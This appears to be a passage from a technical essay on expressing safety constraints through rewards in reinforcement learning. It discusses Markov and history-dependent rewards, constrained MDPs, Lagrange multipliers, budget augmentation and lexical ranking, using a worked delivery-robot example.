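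Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe exactly which sets of policies can be the optimal set for a Markov reward. The designer must be able to write down a non-empty list of permitted actions for each state, such that a policy belongs to the set if and only if it always chooses from these lists. (Strictly, this holds if a policy must be optimal from every state to count as optimal.)

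Given such lists, the designer can assign a reward of 0 to permitted actions and −1 to all others, so the optimal policies are those that use only permitted actions. Conversely, any Markov reward gives each action in each state a best achievable value, and the optimal policies are those that always choose an action with the highest value. Each state's list therefore contains the actions that tie for the highest value there.

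In the one-way system, the list would have to include both corridors at both ends, which would also permit using the same corridor twice. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express "always go in the same direction" on a grid while leaving the choice of direction open. A Markov reward also cannot make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because always playing rock would be optimal too.

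A designer who only wants to enforce the one-way rule can avoid this problem by choosing a direction. Rewarding the robot for taking the north corridor out and the south corridor back makes one acceptable policy better than the other three policies. The robot then follows the rule, but it can no longer go round the other way when that would be quicker.

In an MDP with discounting and finitely many states and actions, some Markov reward enforces a "never" constraint exactly when some safe policy chooses its actions from the current state alone. If such a policy exists, the designer can penalise every departure from it. Otherwise, no Markov reward can enforce the constraint, because every Markov reward has at least one optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and that policy would be unsafe.

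Suppose a robot mops the floor as it goes and must never use the same corridor twice in a row, because the floor is still wet. Each time it leaves the depot, it has to choose north or south and can't wait. If the depot is its only state, a policy without memory either always chooses the same corridor or chooses at random. Both break the rule, so no Markov reward can enforce it. Including the robot's last corridor in the state is enough to fix this.

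The same repair works for the one-way system. Once the state at the desk includes the corridor the robot arrived by, the designer can permit either corridor on the way out and only the other on the way back. Both directions are then optimal. Bowling and colleagues credit this kind of repair to Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*. Bowling and colleagues also explain the failure using their fifth axiom, which implies that a preference between two continuations can't reverse because of the step before them. In the one-way system it does reverse, because the better corridor back is whichever one the robot didn't take on the way out.

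### Searching for a Markov reward

With many states, it may be hard to see whether a suitable Markov reward exists. Abel and colleagues give a method that takes a list of acceptable policies and either finds a Markov reward that makes exactly those policies optimal or shows that none exists. The method considers only policies that always choose the same action in a given state.

1. For each policy on the list, calculate how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these visit counts multiplied by the corresponding rewards.
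2. Find the fringe, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Calculate their visit counts too.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all the acceptable policies to have equal value, and every fringe policy to be worse by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards work. If the largest possible ε is 0, no Markov reward does.

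All the requirements are linear in the rewards, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The method can ignore unacceptable policies outside the fringe because any policy can be improved into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time. If every fringe policy is worse than every acceptable policy, the optimal policy must be acceptable. Improving an unacceptable policy into the optimal one therefore passes through the fringe, so the unacceptable policy is no better than some fringe policy.

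In the one-way system, the fringe consists of the two policies that use the same corridor both ways. Requiring each to be worse than the acceptable policies by at least ε gives V(NN) + V(SS) + 2ε ≤ V(NS) + V(SN). The two sums of values are equal, so ε can't be positive, and the method reports that no Markov reward exists.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by generating random lists of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 lists had no suitable Markov reward. Failures became more common as the policies on a list differed more from one another. The results show that the one-way system isn't a rare exception, but they don't show how often real safety rules fail, because random lists don't resemble the constraints designers usually write.

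They also used the method to design a reward for a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent moved in a safe direction and relied on slips to make progress. A standard learning algorithm quickly learned one of these policies from the designed reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

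The running time depends on the length of the list. With ten states and three actions there are 59,049 policies, and a designer who wanted every safe one to be optimal might have to list most of them. Enforcement alone requires listing just one good safe policy. The problem also becomes NP-hard if the rewards can take only a limited set of values, such as 0 and 1.

### Several rewards at once

Another possible repair is to use several Markov rewards and accept a policy if its expected return for each reward meets that reward's minimum. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) studies this approach.

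For the one-way system, two rewards are enough to separate the four policies. One gives 1 for each use of the south corridor, with a minimum of 2. The other gives −1 for each use, with a minimum of −8. Together they require the discounted number of uses to lie between 2 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policies score as follows:

| Way out | Way back | Discounted uses of the south corridor | Within the limits |
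|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 0 | No |
| North | South | 4.74 | Yes |
| South | North | 5.26 | Yes |
| South | South | 10 | No |

Miura proves that a set of rewards, each with a required minimum, can always separate acceptable deterministic policies from unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. This takes at most one reward per unacceptable policy. The proof represents each policy's visit counts as a point in space. Each reward and its minimum define a flat boundary with the acceptable policies on one side. Suitable boundaries exist if and only if no unacceptable point is a weighted average of acceptable points.

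That condition causes trouble when the robot can randomise. A robot that tosses a coin before every journey uses the south corridor 5 times on the discounted count, which is within the limits, but it comes back the way it went out on half of its round trips. Its visit counts are the exact average of the two acceptable policies' counts, so no number of extra rewards can exclude it. Several rewards can describe a larger range of tasks than one reward can, but they don't enforce this "never" constraint, whereas remembering the outward corridor does.

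### The memory that a history-dependent reward needs

If the designer can use the whole history, any utility function over histories can be turned into a reward. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the change in utility that it causes:

r(step after h) = u(h followed by the step) − u(h)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, because the intermediate terms cancel. For example, let u be the task reward so far, minus 15 if the history contains a violation. Each step's reward is then its task reward, minus 15 if that step is the first violation.

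Memory is again the difficulty, because u may depend on every detail of the history. Bowling and colleagues warn that a real agent or observer may be unable to remember all of it. A learning algorithm that treated each long history as a separate state would hardly ever see the same state twice.

Many safety rules need far less, because the designer can merge histories using Pitis's rule. The clean-room rule, for example, needs only the contamination bit, no matter how many trips the robot makes.

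### Violations that leave no trace

So far, the agent has always observed what it needed to remember. Suppose instead that dust from the store sometimes drifts into a hallway. A robot that passes through has a 2% chance of picking some up, and it can't detect the dust. Even if the robot remembers everything it has seen, it can't tell whether it is contaminated.

The designer may know more than the robot. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by giving the designer a separate stream of observations, which the reward can depend on. The designer can then penalise the robot if an inspection of the clean room finds dust that the robot brought in. But the robot can't tell the dangerous days from the others, so after using the hallway it must either always stay out of the clean room or sometimes break the rule. A delivery earns 10 and the penalty applies with probability 0.02, so only a penalty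 above 10 / 0.02 = 500 keeps the robot out.

If the designer can't detect the violation either, the reward can still include the expected penalty. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, shows that replacing a hidden reward with its expected value, given everything observed so far, leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged. The designer subtracts 12 every time the robot enters the clean room after using the hallway, instead of 600 on the 2% of those occasions when it is contaminated. The larger state must now store the probability of contamination, because nobody knows whether the robot is contaminated. *Enabling Markovian Representations under Imperfect Information* gives a general method for converting problems with both hidden states and history-dependent rewards into equivalent Markov ones.

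This substitution depends on the designer's probabilities. If the model gives dust no chance of drifting into the hallway, the penalty is zero and the robot goes straight in. Kosoy also gives an example in which learning can't correct the model. One action leads to a state worth 1 and another to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and it observes the same thing whatever it does. If both possibilities are equally likely, each action's expected reward stays at 0.5 however much experience the agent gets. If the state worth 0 were a violation, every policy would be unsafe under at least one of the two possibilities, however much the agent remembered.

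Kosoy responds by defining rewards in terms of what the agent could in principle observe. For any such reward, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate, though the experiment may be expensive or destructive. In one of Kosoy's examples, a machine shapes metal inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look at the metal ruins it.

Suppose the delivery robot has a test with a smaller penalty. It can swab itself after using the hallway, for a penalty of 1, and the swab always detects dust. The result is negative 98% of the time, and the robot can then enter the clean room. Swabbing and then delivering if the result is negative is worth 0.98 × 10 − 1 = 8.8 on average, compared with 0 for leaving the parcel behind. The robot now has a useful result to remember, and one extra bit is again enough to store it.

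### Constraints on what could happen

Some constraints concern what the agent is able to do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. Their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which the agent can satisfy without ever returning.

Suppose a robot must never enter a place it cannot leave. It can deliver a parcel to a desk by a long route for a reward of 6, or to a drop box behind a fire door for a reward of 10. In one building, the fire door locks behind the robot and there is no other way out. In another, the door opens from both sides. The history "went through the fire door, delivered the parcel" breaks the rule in the first building but not in the second. A reward function that depends only on this history gives the same reward in both. A penalty above 4 for using the fire door stops the robot from getting trapped in the first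 building, but also makes it take the long route in the second, where the door is safe.

More memory can't fix this, because the two histories are identical. The reward also has to depend on the environment's transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate define a modal reward function that takes these probabilities as an input. They prove that for any one environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies the same way the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment makes no real difference.

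A designer with an accurate model can therefore turn the constraint into an ordinary one by searching backward from the depot for the states from which the robot can return, then penalising the robot for entering any other state. This search is much like the one for the viability kernel. If there are only a few possible buildings and the robot can tell which one it is in, adding the building to the state also works.

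Skalse and Abate consider this unsatisfactory because it requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to work without. The objection matters less to a designer who has already built a model to find the reachable histories. But they also give a good reason to want modal constraints. A risky state may lead to an unsafe one more easily in the real world than in a simulator, so an agent trained to avoid risky states is likely to be safer in the real world than one trained only to avoid unsafe ones.

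They sketch a way to learn such tasks without a model. While learning its main task, the agent also estimates how well it could do at a side task, such as getting back to the start, and the main reward depends on this estimate. Their example multiplies the agent's ordinary reward by a number that falls to zero when it can't return. They argue that the method should converge to an optimal policy in simple cases, but haven't implemented it.

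In this example, multiplying a negative reward by zero would make a violation attractive, as in the training of the four-legged robot. Subtracting a large enough penalty when the robot can't return would avoid this. The robot also has to learn the estimate from experience, so it may have to get stuck behind a few doors before it learns which ones lock.

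## Limits on average cost or on the probability of harm

The constraints so far have been bans. Many real requirements set a limit above zero, such as at most three accidents in a hundred trips. A penalty handles such a limit much less well than it handles a ban, even though the limit looks like a slightly relaxed ban.

### Three accidents in a hundred trips

Suppose the building's owner accepts accidents on up to 3% of trips, counting those involving either people or shelves. A corridor trip ends in an accident with probability 0.3, so the robot may take the corridor on a randomly chosen 10% of its trips. It then earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 per trip on average, the most it can earn within the limit.

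Now subtract a penalty P for each accident. If the robot takes the corridor with probability x and the long way otherwise, its expected return is

x(10 − 0.3P) + (1 − x) · 6 = 6 + x(4 − 0.3P).

This is a straight line in x, so its highest point is at one end unless the line is flat.

| Penalty per accident | Optimal share of corridor trips | Accident probability | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
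| Below 13.3 | All | 0.3 | 10 |
| Exactly 13.3 (4/0.3) | Any share | 0 to 0.3 | 6 to 10 |
| Above 13.3 | None | 0 | 6 |

Only a penalty of 13.3 makes the 10% mixture optimal, and it makes every other mixture optimal too. A higher penalty keeps the robot under the 3% limit, but it does so by banning accidents entirely, so the robot loses the extra 0.4 per trip that the owner was willing to allow.

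Learning algorithms that keep the agent partly random can hide this problem. At a temperature of 1, a robot choosing between these two routes would take the corridor on 10% of trips if the penalty were about 20.7. The designer would have to find a new penalty whenever the temperature or the route rewards changed.

A 3% limit applies to the policy's whole distribution over histories rather than to individual histories, because a trip on which a shelf falls is acceptable if such trips are rare enough. The owner wants to penalize only the excess over 3%, for example with a penalty of 20 × max(0, 0.3x − 0.03). With that penalty, the best policy is the 10% mixture. But no reward function on histories can produce it. Expected return is an average over histories, so it changes at a constant rate as x grows and can't rise until the probability of harm reaches 3% and then fall.

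A ban avoids this because it applies to each trajectory separately. Massiani and colleagues show that the designer can delete every action that leaves the viability kernel and treat what remains as an ordinary MDP. That MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, which doesn't depend on where the agent is likely to start. With a positive limit, neither property is guaranteed.

### Constrained MDPs and occupancy measures

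The standard model for such limits is the constrained MDP introduced earlier. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) uses a common version that discounts costs as well as rewards.

When the environment is small and its probabilities are known, the designer can solve this problem exactly by choosing how often the agent takes each action instead of choosing a policy directly. The occupancy measure of a policy is

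ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at time t).

These are the discounted visit counts from the previous section, scaled so that they add up to 1. Expected costs, like expected returns, are weighted sums of them. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, describes the resulting method:

1. Treat the values ν(s, a) as unknowns that can't be negative.
2. For each state s, require Σₐ ν(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ ν(s′, a′) · p(s | s′, a′), where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum covers all states s′ and actions a′. This ensures that the agent visits s only as often as it starts or arrives there.
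3. Require each expected cost to stay within its limit, and maximise the expected reward. Everything is linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program.
4. In each state, choose action a with probability ν(s, a) divided by the total for that state.

The delivery robot makes one decision, so the program's unknowns are the shares of trips by the corridor (c), the long way (l) and the roof (r). The program maximises 10c + 6l + 0r subject to c + l + r = 1 and 0.3c ≤ 0.03. The solution is c = 0.1 and l = 0.9.

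Szepesvári notes that with n limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. Even this much randomness may be unwelcome, because it raises questions of accountability. An owner might not want to tell an injured visitor that the robot had picked the corridor at random.

Ruling out randomisation makes the problem much harder. Szepesvári gives a proof that checking whether any deterministic policy without memory meets the limits is NP-hard. Suppose one-way corridors link N rooms, and the robot earns 1 each time it leaves the first room. If it comes back to that room every m steps, its discounted return is 1/(1 − γᵐ). An upper and a lower limit can together force this return to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ). The robot must then visit every room exactly once before it comes back to the first. Deciding whether such a tour exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

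### The right price and the wrong policy

A designer who wants to use ordinary reinforcement learning can try to turn the limit into a price. Let V(π) be the policy's expected task reward, C(π) its expected cost and d the limit. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ is a price per unit of cost and is never negative. For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising the Lagrangian is the same as maximising the task reward with a penalty of λ. For the delivery robot, the Lagrangian is 6 + 4x − λ(0.3x − 0.03).

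| Price λ | Best share of corridor trips | Highest value of the Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | 7.3 |
| 13.3 | Any share | 6.4 |
| 20 | None | 6.6 |

The 10% mixture earns 6.4 and its cost equals the limit, so its Lagrangian is 6.4 for every value of the Lagrange multiplier. The last column therefore can't fall below 6.4. Strong duality holds for constrained MDPs, so the lowest value in this column equals the best reward achievable within the limit.

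Duality gives the correct penalty for accidents and the correct reward, but not the correct policy. The penalty is the same whether the owner allows accidents on 1%, 3% or 20% of trips, so a robot can't infer the limit from the penalty alone.

The two-action example from Massiani and colleagues, in which the agent is indifferent between safety and failure, also shows how discounting affects a limit. The safe action earns nothing, and the unsafe one earns 1 and leads to failure one step later. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. A failure one step later adds only 0.1 to the discounted risk, so the agent may take the unsafe action, and therefore fail, with probability 0.1, which is ten times the limit. A penalty p for failure is also discounted by one step, so the unsafe action is worth 1 − 0.1p, and the agent is indifferent when p is 10.

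Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 in the main reward and −1 in a secondary reward. On the right, it can only stay, which earns +1 in both. Only the first step counts, and the expected secondary reward must be at least 0. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4. Always moving right gives an expected secondary reward of −0.5, which breaks the limit. Always staying meets the limit and gives an expected main reward of 0.25. The best policy moves right from the left state with probability 1/3 and gives an expected main reward of 0.5, twice that of the best deterministic policy within the limit.

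Adding λ times the secondary reward to the main one makes moving worth 1 − λ and staying worth 0. The agent always moves if λ is below 1, never moves if it is above 1, and is indifferent at 1. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier solves the problem. More generally, every ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic optimal policy, so a single combined reward can't rule out all deterministic policies, even when all of them are wrong for the constrained problem.

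Szepesvári compares this to rock, paper, scissors. If Bob plays each move equally often, Alice does equally well on average with any strategy. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper, so only playing each move equally often protects her from his response. Similarly, the robot needs a policy that would still be best if somebody reset the penalty in response to it. The penalty should rise if the robot takes the corridor on more than 10% of trips and fall if it takes the corridor on fewer.

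In these examples, the designer can at least make the agent obey the limit by setting the penalty too high. That isn't always possible with several requirements. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing evenly between the two available actions solves the problem. Suppose the designer instead tries to produce this policy with a reward of 1 for the base and a separate weight for each region. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two regions. If one region's weight is above 1 and above the other region's, the agent stays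 in that region forever. The desired policy is optimal only when both weights equal 1, and then every policy is optimal.

If the robot can't randomise, there may be no fixed penalty that makes the best policy optimal. Suppose there is also a side door route, which earns 7 and has an accident on 10% of trips, and the limit is 10%. The side door is the best deterministic choice, but no fixed penalty makes it optimal, because the penalty would have to be below 10 for it to beat the long way and above 15 for it to beat the corridor. *Position* explains that this can happen whenever the trade-off between reward and cost is non-convex, which is common when training neural networks.

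### Two axioms that a limit breaks

Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the axioms of expected utility. Under the independence axiom, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C, whatever C is.

The owner's limit breaks this axiom. Let A be the policy of always taking the long way, and B the policy of taking the corridor on a fifth of trips. B earns 6.8 but has accidents on 6% of trips, which is over the limit, so the owner prefers A. Suppose each policy is then mixed evenly with always taking the long way. A stays the same, but the mixture with B takes the corridor on only a tenth of trips. That mixture is within the limit and earns 6.4, so the owner prefers it to A.

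In the paper's example, an agent moves left (L) or right (R) twice, and a secondary reward must average at least 0. LL violates this limit and an even mixture of RL and RR satisfies it, so the mixture is better. But RR's secondary reward is high enough that mixing either option evenly with RR satisfies the limit. The mixture containing LL is then better because it earns more of the main reward.

The limit also breaks the continuity axiom, which requires some gamble between the best and worst of three options to match the middle one. Let A be the 10% mixture, B the long way and C always taking the corridor. The 10% mixture already uses the whole allowance, so any chance of C takes it over the limit and makes it worse than B. With no chance of C, it is better than B. No gamble is exactly as good. (The paper's own example for continuity treats RR as breaking the limit, which contradicts its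 independence example, but the argument doesn't depend on this.)

A ban also breaks continuity, though this doesn't matter when a finite penalty is enough to enforce the ban. But a ban needn't break independence, because the designer can rank policies first by their probability of violation and then by task reward. With a positive limit, the robot can toss a coin to create the gambles that break independence.

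### Is a limit a proper goal?

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained MDPs don't always respect their notion of "goals and purposes". On this view the reward hypothesis still holds, because it covers only preferences that obey the axioms. Szepesvári agrees about the mathematics but concludes that the hypothesis "appears to be limiting", because the problems people want to solve are usually easiest to state with several objectives, and a fixed combination of rewards can't solve them in general.

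There is a good case that the owner's preferences are odd. By choosing the 10% mixture over the long way, the owner accepts three accidents per hundred trips in return for 40 points of task reward, or 13.3 points per accident. The owner would then refuse a fourth accident for any amount of reward, though it would do no more harm than the third. If the owner could say how many points of task reward would make up for an accident, the robot should use either the corridor every time or the long way every time. The random choice between routes is also hard to defend once it has been made. On the trips when the robot takes the corridor, the people there face a 30% chance of an accident, which the owner wouldn't accept as a general rule. In Szepesvári's example, how often the agent should move right from the left-hand state depends on how often it would have started somewhere else.

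But limits are often set by others, such as lawmakers or insurers, and the designer isn't free to replace them with a penalty. A limit also keeps its meaning when circumstances change. If roadworks reduce the value of the long way from 6 to 5, the penalty that makes the two routes equally good rises from 13.3 to 16.7. A robot with a fixed penalty of 14 would switch from never using the corridor to always using it, while a 3% limit would still cap the probability of harm at 3%. *Position* adds that limits help with accountability. An outsider can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and anyone who relaxes the limit has to do so openly, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning.

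The expected-utility argument is strongest when the designer can put a value on the harm and has the authority to trade it off. It is much weaker when the designer has to comply with someone else's rule, because the robot still has to follow the rule even if the designer calls it an improper goal.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) suggests that the two positions differ less than they seem to. It studies goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and action, a class that includes constrained MDPs. It shows that no fixed Markov reward can express such goals in general, but it turns the problem into a game in which one player chooses the policy and another keeps changing the reward. Reward is then enough for learning, as long as it can change. Szepesvári similarly concludes that methods developed for a single reward can solve constrained problems if another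 process adjusts the multipliers.

### Adjusting the price during learning

The usual way to do this is to raise the price when costs exceed the limit and lower it otherwise. After each batch of experience, the algorithm estimates the current cost Ĉ and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĉ − d)),

where α is a step size. If the robot has seven accidents in a hundred trips and α is 50, the price rises by 50 × (0.07 − 0.03) = 2. Zhang and colleagues use a rule of this kind, with an optional cap on the price, and then update the policy.

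The policy can swing back and forth. If the robot fully adapts to each new price, it uses the corridor every time until the price passes 13.3, then never uses it until the price falls again. Szepesvári therefore argues that the price should change much faster than the policy. In a small simulation where the right answer was to choose an action half the time, this arrangement settled on the right policy, though slowly and with oscillations. When the policy changed faster than the price, it kept swinging between the extremes. Szepesvári says that nearly all the papers on learning in constrained MDPs that use two speeds make the policy the faster one, and that he hasn't seen a complete proof that his own arrangement works.

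*Position* compares adjusted multipliers with fixed penalties on a classification task, which doesn't involve an agent. The classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried 20 fixed penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier.

| | Fixed penalty | Adjusted multiplier |
|---|---|---|
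| Settings that landed within one point of 70% | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Accuracy at or nearest the target | 74% | 84% |

The 14 smallest penalties left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The paper acknowledges that a finer search between coefficients of 1 and 2.15 might well have found one that worked. The comparison shows that the multiplier needs much less tuning, and it made each training run only about 5% longer.

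Adjusted multipliers don't always outperform penalty methods, however. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty methods found useful policies within the constraints and did better than some algorithms designed for constrained problems. *Position* also acknowledges that multipliers can oscillate or diverge. It suggests making the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated total, which damps the oscillations but adds another setting to tune.

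### Putting the price into the state

Even when the Lagrange multiplier converges, the policy at the moment training stops may be one of the extreme policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this by making the multiplier part of the state. They train a single policy that covers every value of the multiplier, then keep updating the multiplier while the agent is operating.

Suppose the robot's penalty for an accident rises by 0.97 after a trip with an accident and falls by 0.03 after any other trip. The robot takes the corridor when the penalty is below 13.3 and the long way when it is above. Once the penalty is near 13.3, an accident typically sends the robot the long way for about 30 trips before it tries the corridor again. Rises and falls must balance in the long run, so accidents happen on exactly 3% of trips. The robot uses the corridor on 10% of trips and averages 6.4, as it should.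 It does this without choosing routes at random, because the penalty records how far it has gone over its allowance.

The paper proves that if some policy satisfies every requirement with room to spare, and certain other conditions hold, the agent's long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one and its expected reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible. Here η is the step size and B bounds how far a single step can be from its requirement. In a simulation with four regions, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them, respectively. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

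The guarantee covers only long-run averages. If the delivery robot's penalty per accident starts at zero, the robot takes the corridor for about the first 50 trips and has about 15 accidents before the penalty reaches 13.3. A larger step size shortens this phase but weakens the guarantee about reward. The designer could also start with a high penalty.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

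Another approach is to give the agent a budget for each period and record in the state how much is left. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) does this and changes the reward so that the agent never gains by overspending. The aim is to keep every run within budget with probability one, not just the average across runs. The change works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and one trained policy can handle different budgets.

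A limit that applies to every history, rather than to the average, is again a ban, because any history that exceeds the limit is a bad history. Suppose the delivery robot may have at most three accidents in every hundred trips. The designer keeps count of how many accidents are still allowed and penalises each one after the third by more than 13.3. The best policy then uses the corridor until the third accident, which takes ten corridor trips on average, and takes the long way after that. Its average reward is 6.4 per trip, the same as the 10% mixture, and it never has more than three accidents. A fixed reward can therefore enforce this version of the limit, provided that the state includes the count.

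The effect of the limit depends heavily on the length of the period. Over a ten-trip day, a 3% limit allows 0.3 accidents. A day cannot contain 0.3 of an accident, so the robot has to avoid the corridor completely. Over a hundred trips, the limit allows three accidents, but the robot uses the whole allowance near the beginning.

Several papers use variants of this method. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also adds the cost so far to the state and penalises the agent once it exceeds the limit. Its version covers limits on average cost, on the probability of a high cost, and on the average cost of the worst outcomes.

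*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty that Sootla and colleagues use in theory with a bounded one. The penalty at each step is the change in a function of the agent's running total. These changes cancel over time, so the sum of the penalties depends only on where the running total started and ended.

A budget for *expected* cost needs more care because it depends on what might have happened as well as on what did. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) has the agent divide its budget among the possible outcomes of each action. Suppose the delivery robot makes two trips, can't toss a coin to choose its route, and has a budget of 0.51 expected accidents. It can take the corridor first, at an expected cost of 0.3, and set aside 0.3 for the second trip if the first goes well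 and 0 if it doesn't. The total expected cost is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.51. The robot uses the corridor again only if the first trip had no accident, so the chance outcome of that trip randomizes its second choice in place of a coin toss.

Finding the best division is NP-hard, since it includes the problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag. McMahan's algorithm rounds the budgets to make the problem manageable. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best one within the limit, but it may exceed the limit by a small amount that the designer chooses. A designer who can't accept any excess could set the limit slightly lower.

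### Randomising once instead of at every step

In a constrained MDP with discounted costs, a policy that uses only the current state is enough, provided it can randomise. This isn't true when the limit is on the probability of *ever* causing harm. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must reach a goal while keeping the probability of ever entering a forbidden state below a limit.

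In one example, the agent can wait or try for the goal at each step. Each attempt has a 10% chance of ending the task, either at the goal or in the forbidden state, and otherwise changes nothing. Suppose 10% of the attempts that end the task lead to the forbidden state, and the agent's probability of ever entering that state must not exceed 9%. If the agent tries with any fixed positive probability at each step, the task eventually ends, so the agent enters the forbidden state with probability 10%. Trying less often only delays this. The only policy that ignores the past and stays within the limit is to wait forever, which never reaches the goal.

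The agent can do much better by randomising once, at the start. With probability 0.9 it keeps trying until the task ends, and otherwise it never tries. Overall, it enters the forbidden state with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is exactly the limit, and reaches the goal with probability 0.81. Omidi and colleagues prove that the advantage of such policies can be arbitrarily close to 1.

This affects the linear program too. A version based on long-run frequencies still finds the best achievable probability of reaching the goal, but converting its solution into action probabilities for each state may give a policy that doesn't achieve it. Omidi and colleagues instead use the solution to build two policies and a single lottery between them. The agent has to remember the result, which takes one extra bit of state.

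## When every policy carries some risk

A ban is easy to handle when at least one policy never breaks it. Suppose the designer now learns that one in a hundred trips along the long way ends with the robot hitting somebody or knocking over a shelf. The long way still earns 6 per trip, and the corridor still earns 10, with an accident on 30% of trips.

The only safe option left is for the robot to rattle the locked roof door and deliver nothing. With a penalty of P per accident, the long way is worth 6 − 0.01P, so any penalty above 600 enforces the constraint by making the robot stay at the door. Suppose the parcels are medicines for a clinic, so the owner removes the roof door from the robot's options. Every remaining policy has some chance of an accident, so no reward function can enforce the constraint, and the designer has to decide which risks the robot should take.

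### Infinite penalties and penalties that are too large

An infinite penalty rules out unsafe policies if a safe policy exists, because only the safe policies then have a finite value. If no safe policy exists, the corridor is worth 10 − 0.3 × ∞ and the long way is worth 6 − 0.01 × ∞, which are both minus infinity. Every policy is tied for best, so an optimal robot may use the corridor on every trip.

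In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) describes a doctor who must choose between three cures for a fatal disease. The cures kill the patient with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If a death counts as infinitely bad, all three have the same expected value, although the doctor should obviously choose the last.

Finite penalties do distinguish between the routes. The robot prefers the long way if 6 − 0.01P > 10 − 0.3P, that is, if P exceeds 4/0.29, or about 13.8. The threshold is still the gain in task reward divided by a probability, which is now the *extra* risk of an accident.

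A penalty can also be too large for the designer's purposes. Suppose a third route, through the basement, is very slow and only slightly safer than the long way.

| Route | Task reward | Accident probability | Best when the penalty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 0.3 | Below 13.8 |
| Long way | 6 | 0.01 | Between 13.8 and 50,000 |
| Basement | 1 | 0.0099 | Above 50,000 |

Using the basement loses 5 points per trip and prevents one accident in 10,000 trips, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty for an accident is more than 50,000 points. When a safe policy existed, raising the penalty past the threshold never changed which policies were optimal. Here it can, so the designer has to decide how bad an accident is.

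### Four rules and what they give up

A designer who doesn't want to use an infinite penalty has four main alternatives.

| Rule | What the robot does | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 50 per accident | Takes the long way | The principle that no reward can justify an accident |
| Minimise the accident probability | Takes the basement | Any incentive to do the task well |
| Keep the accident probability to 2% per trip | Takes the long way, and the corridor on about 3% of trips | Any reason to reduce risks that are already within the limit |
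| Rank by accident probability, then by task reward | Takes the basement | Any amount of task reward for the smallest cut in risk |

With the finite penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh the harm. At 50 per accident, the robot would go back to the corridor if corridor trips earned more than 20.5. Minimising the probability of an accident avoids this trade-off, but leaves the robot indifferent between equally risky policies. If leaving the parcel in the basement doesn't change the risk, the robot has no reason to deliver it.

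A limit on the probability has the same problems as constrained MDPs, and it also has to be achievable. If the limit were 0.5%, no policy could meet it, so the rule would give the robot no guidance.

The last rule is called lexical ranking, because it works like alphabetical order. The robot compares accident probabilities first and looks at task reward only to break ties. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the designer can apply it as follows:

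1. For each state, calculate the lowest accident probability that any policy can achieve from there.
2. Delete every action that makes this probability unattainable.
3. Maximise task reward using the remaining actions.

Lexical ranking differs from a ban only when some risk is unavoidable, because when a safe policy exists, step 2 deletes the actions that leave the viability kernel.

### The price of lexical ranking

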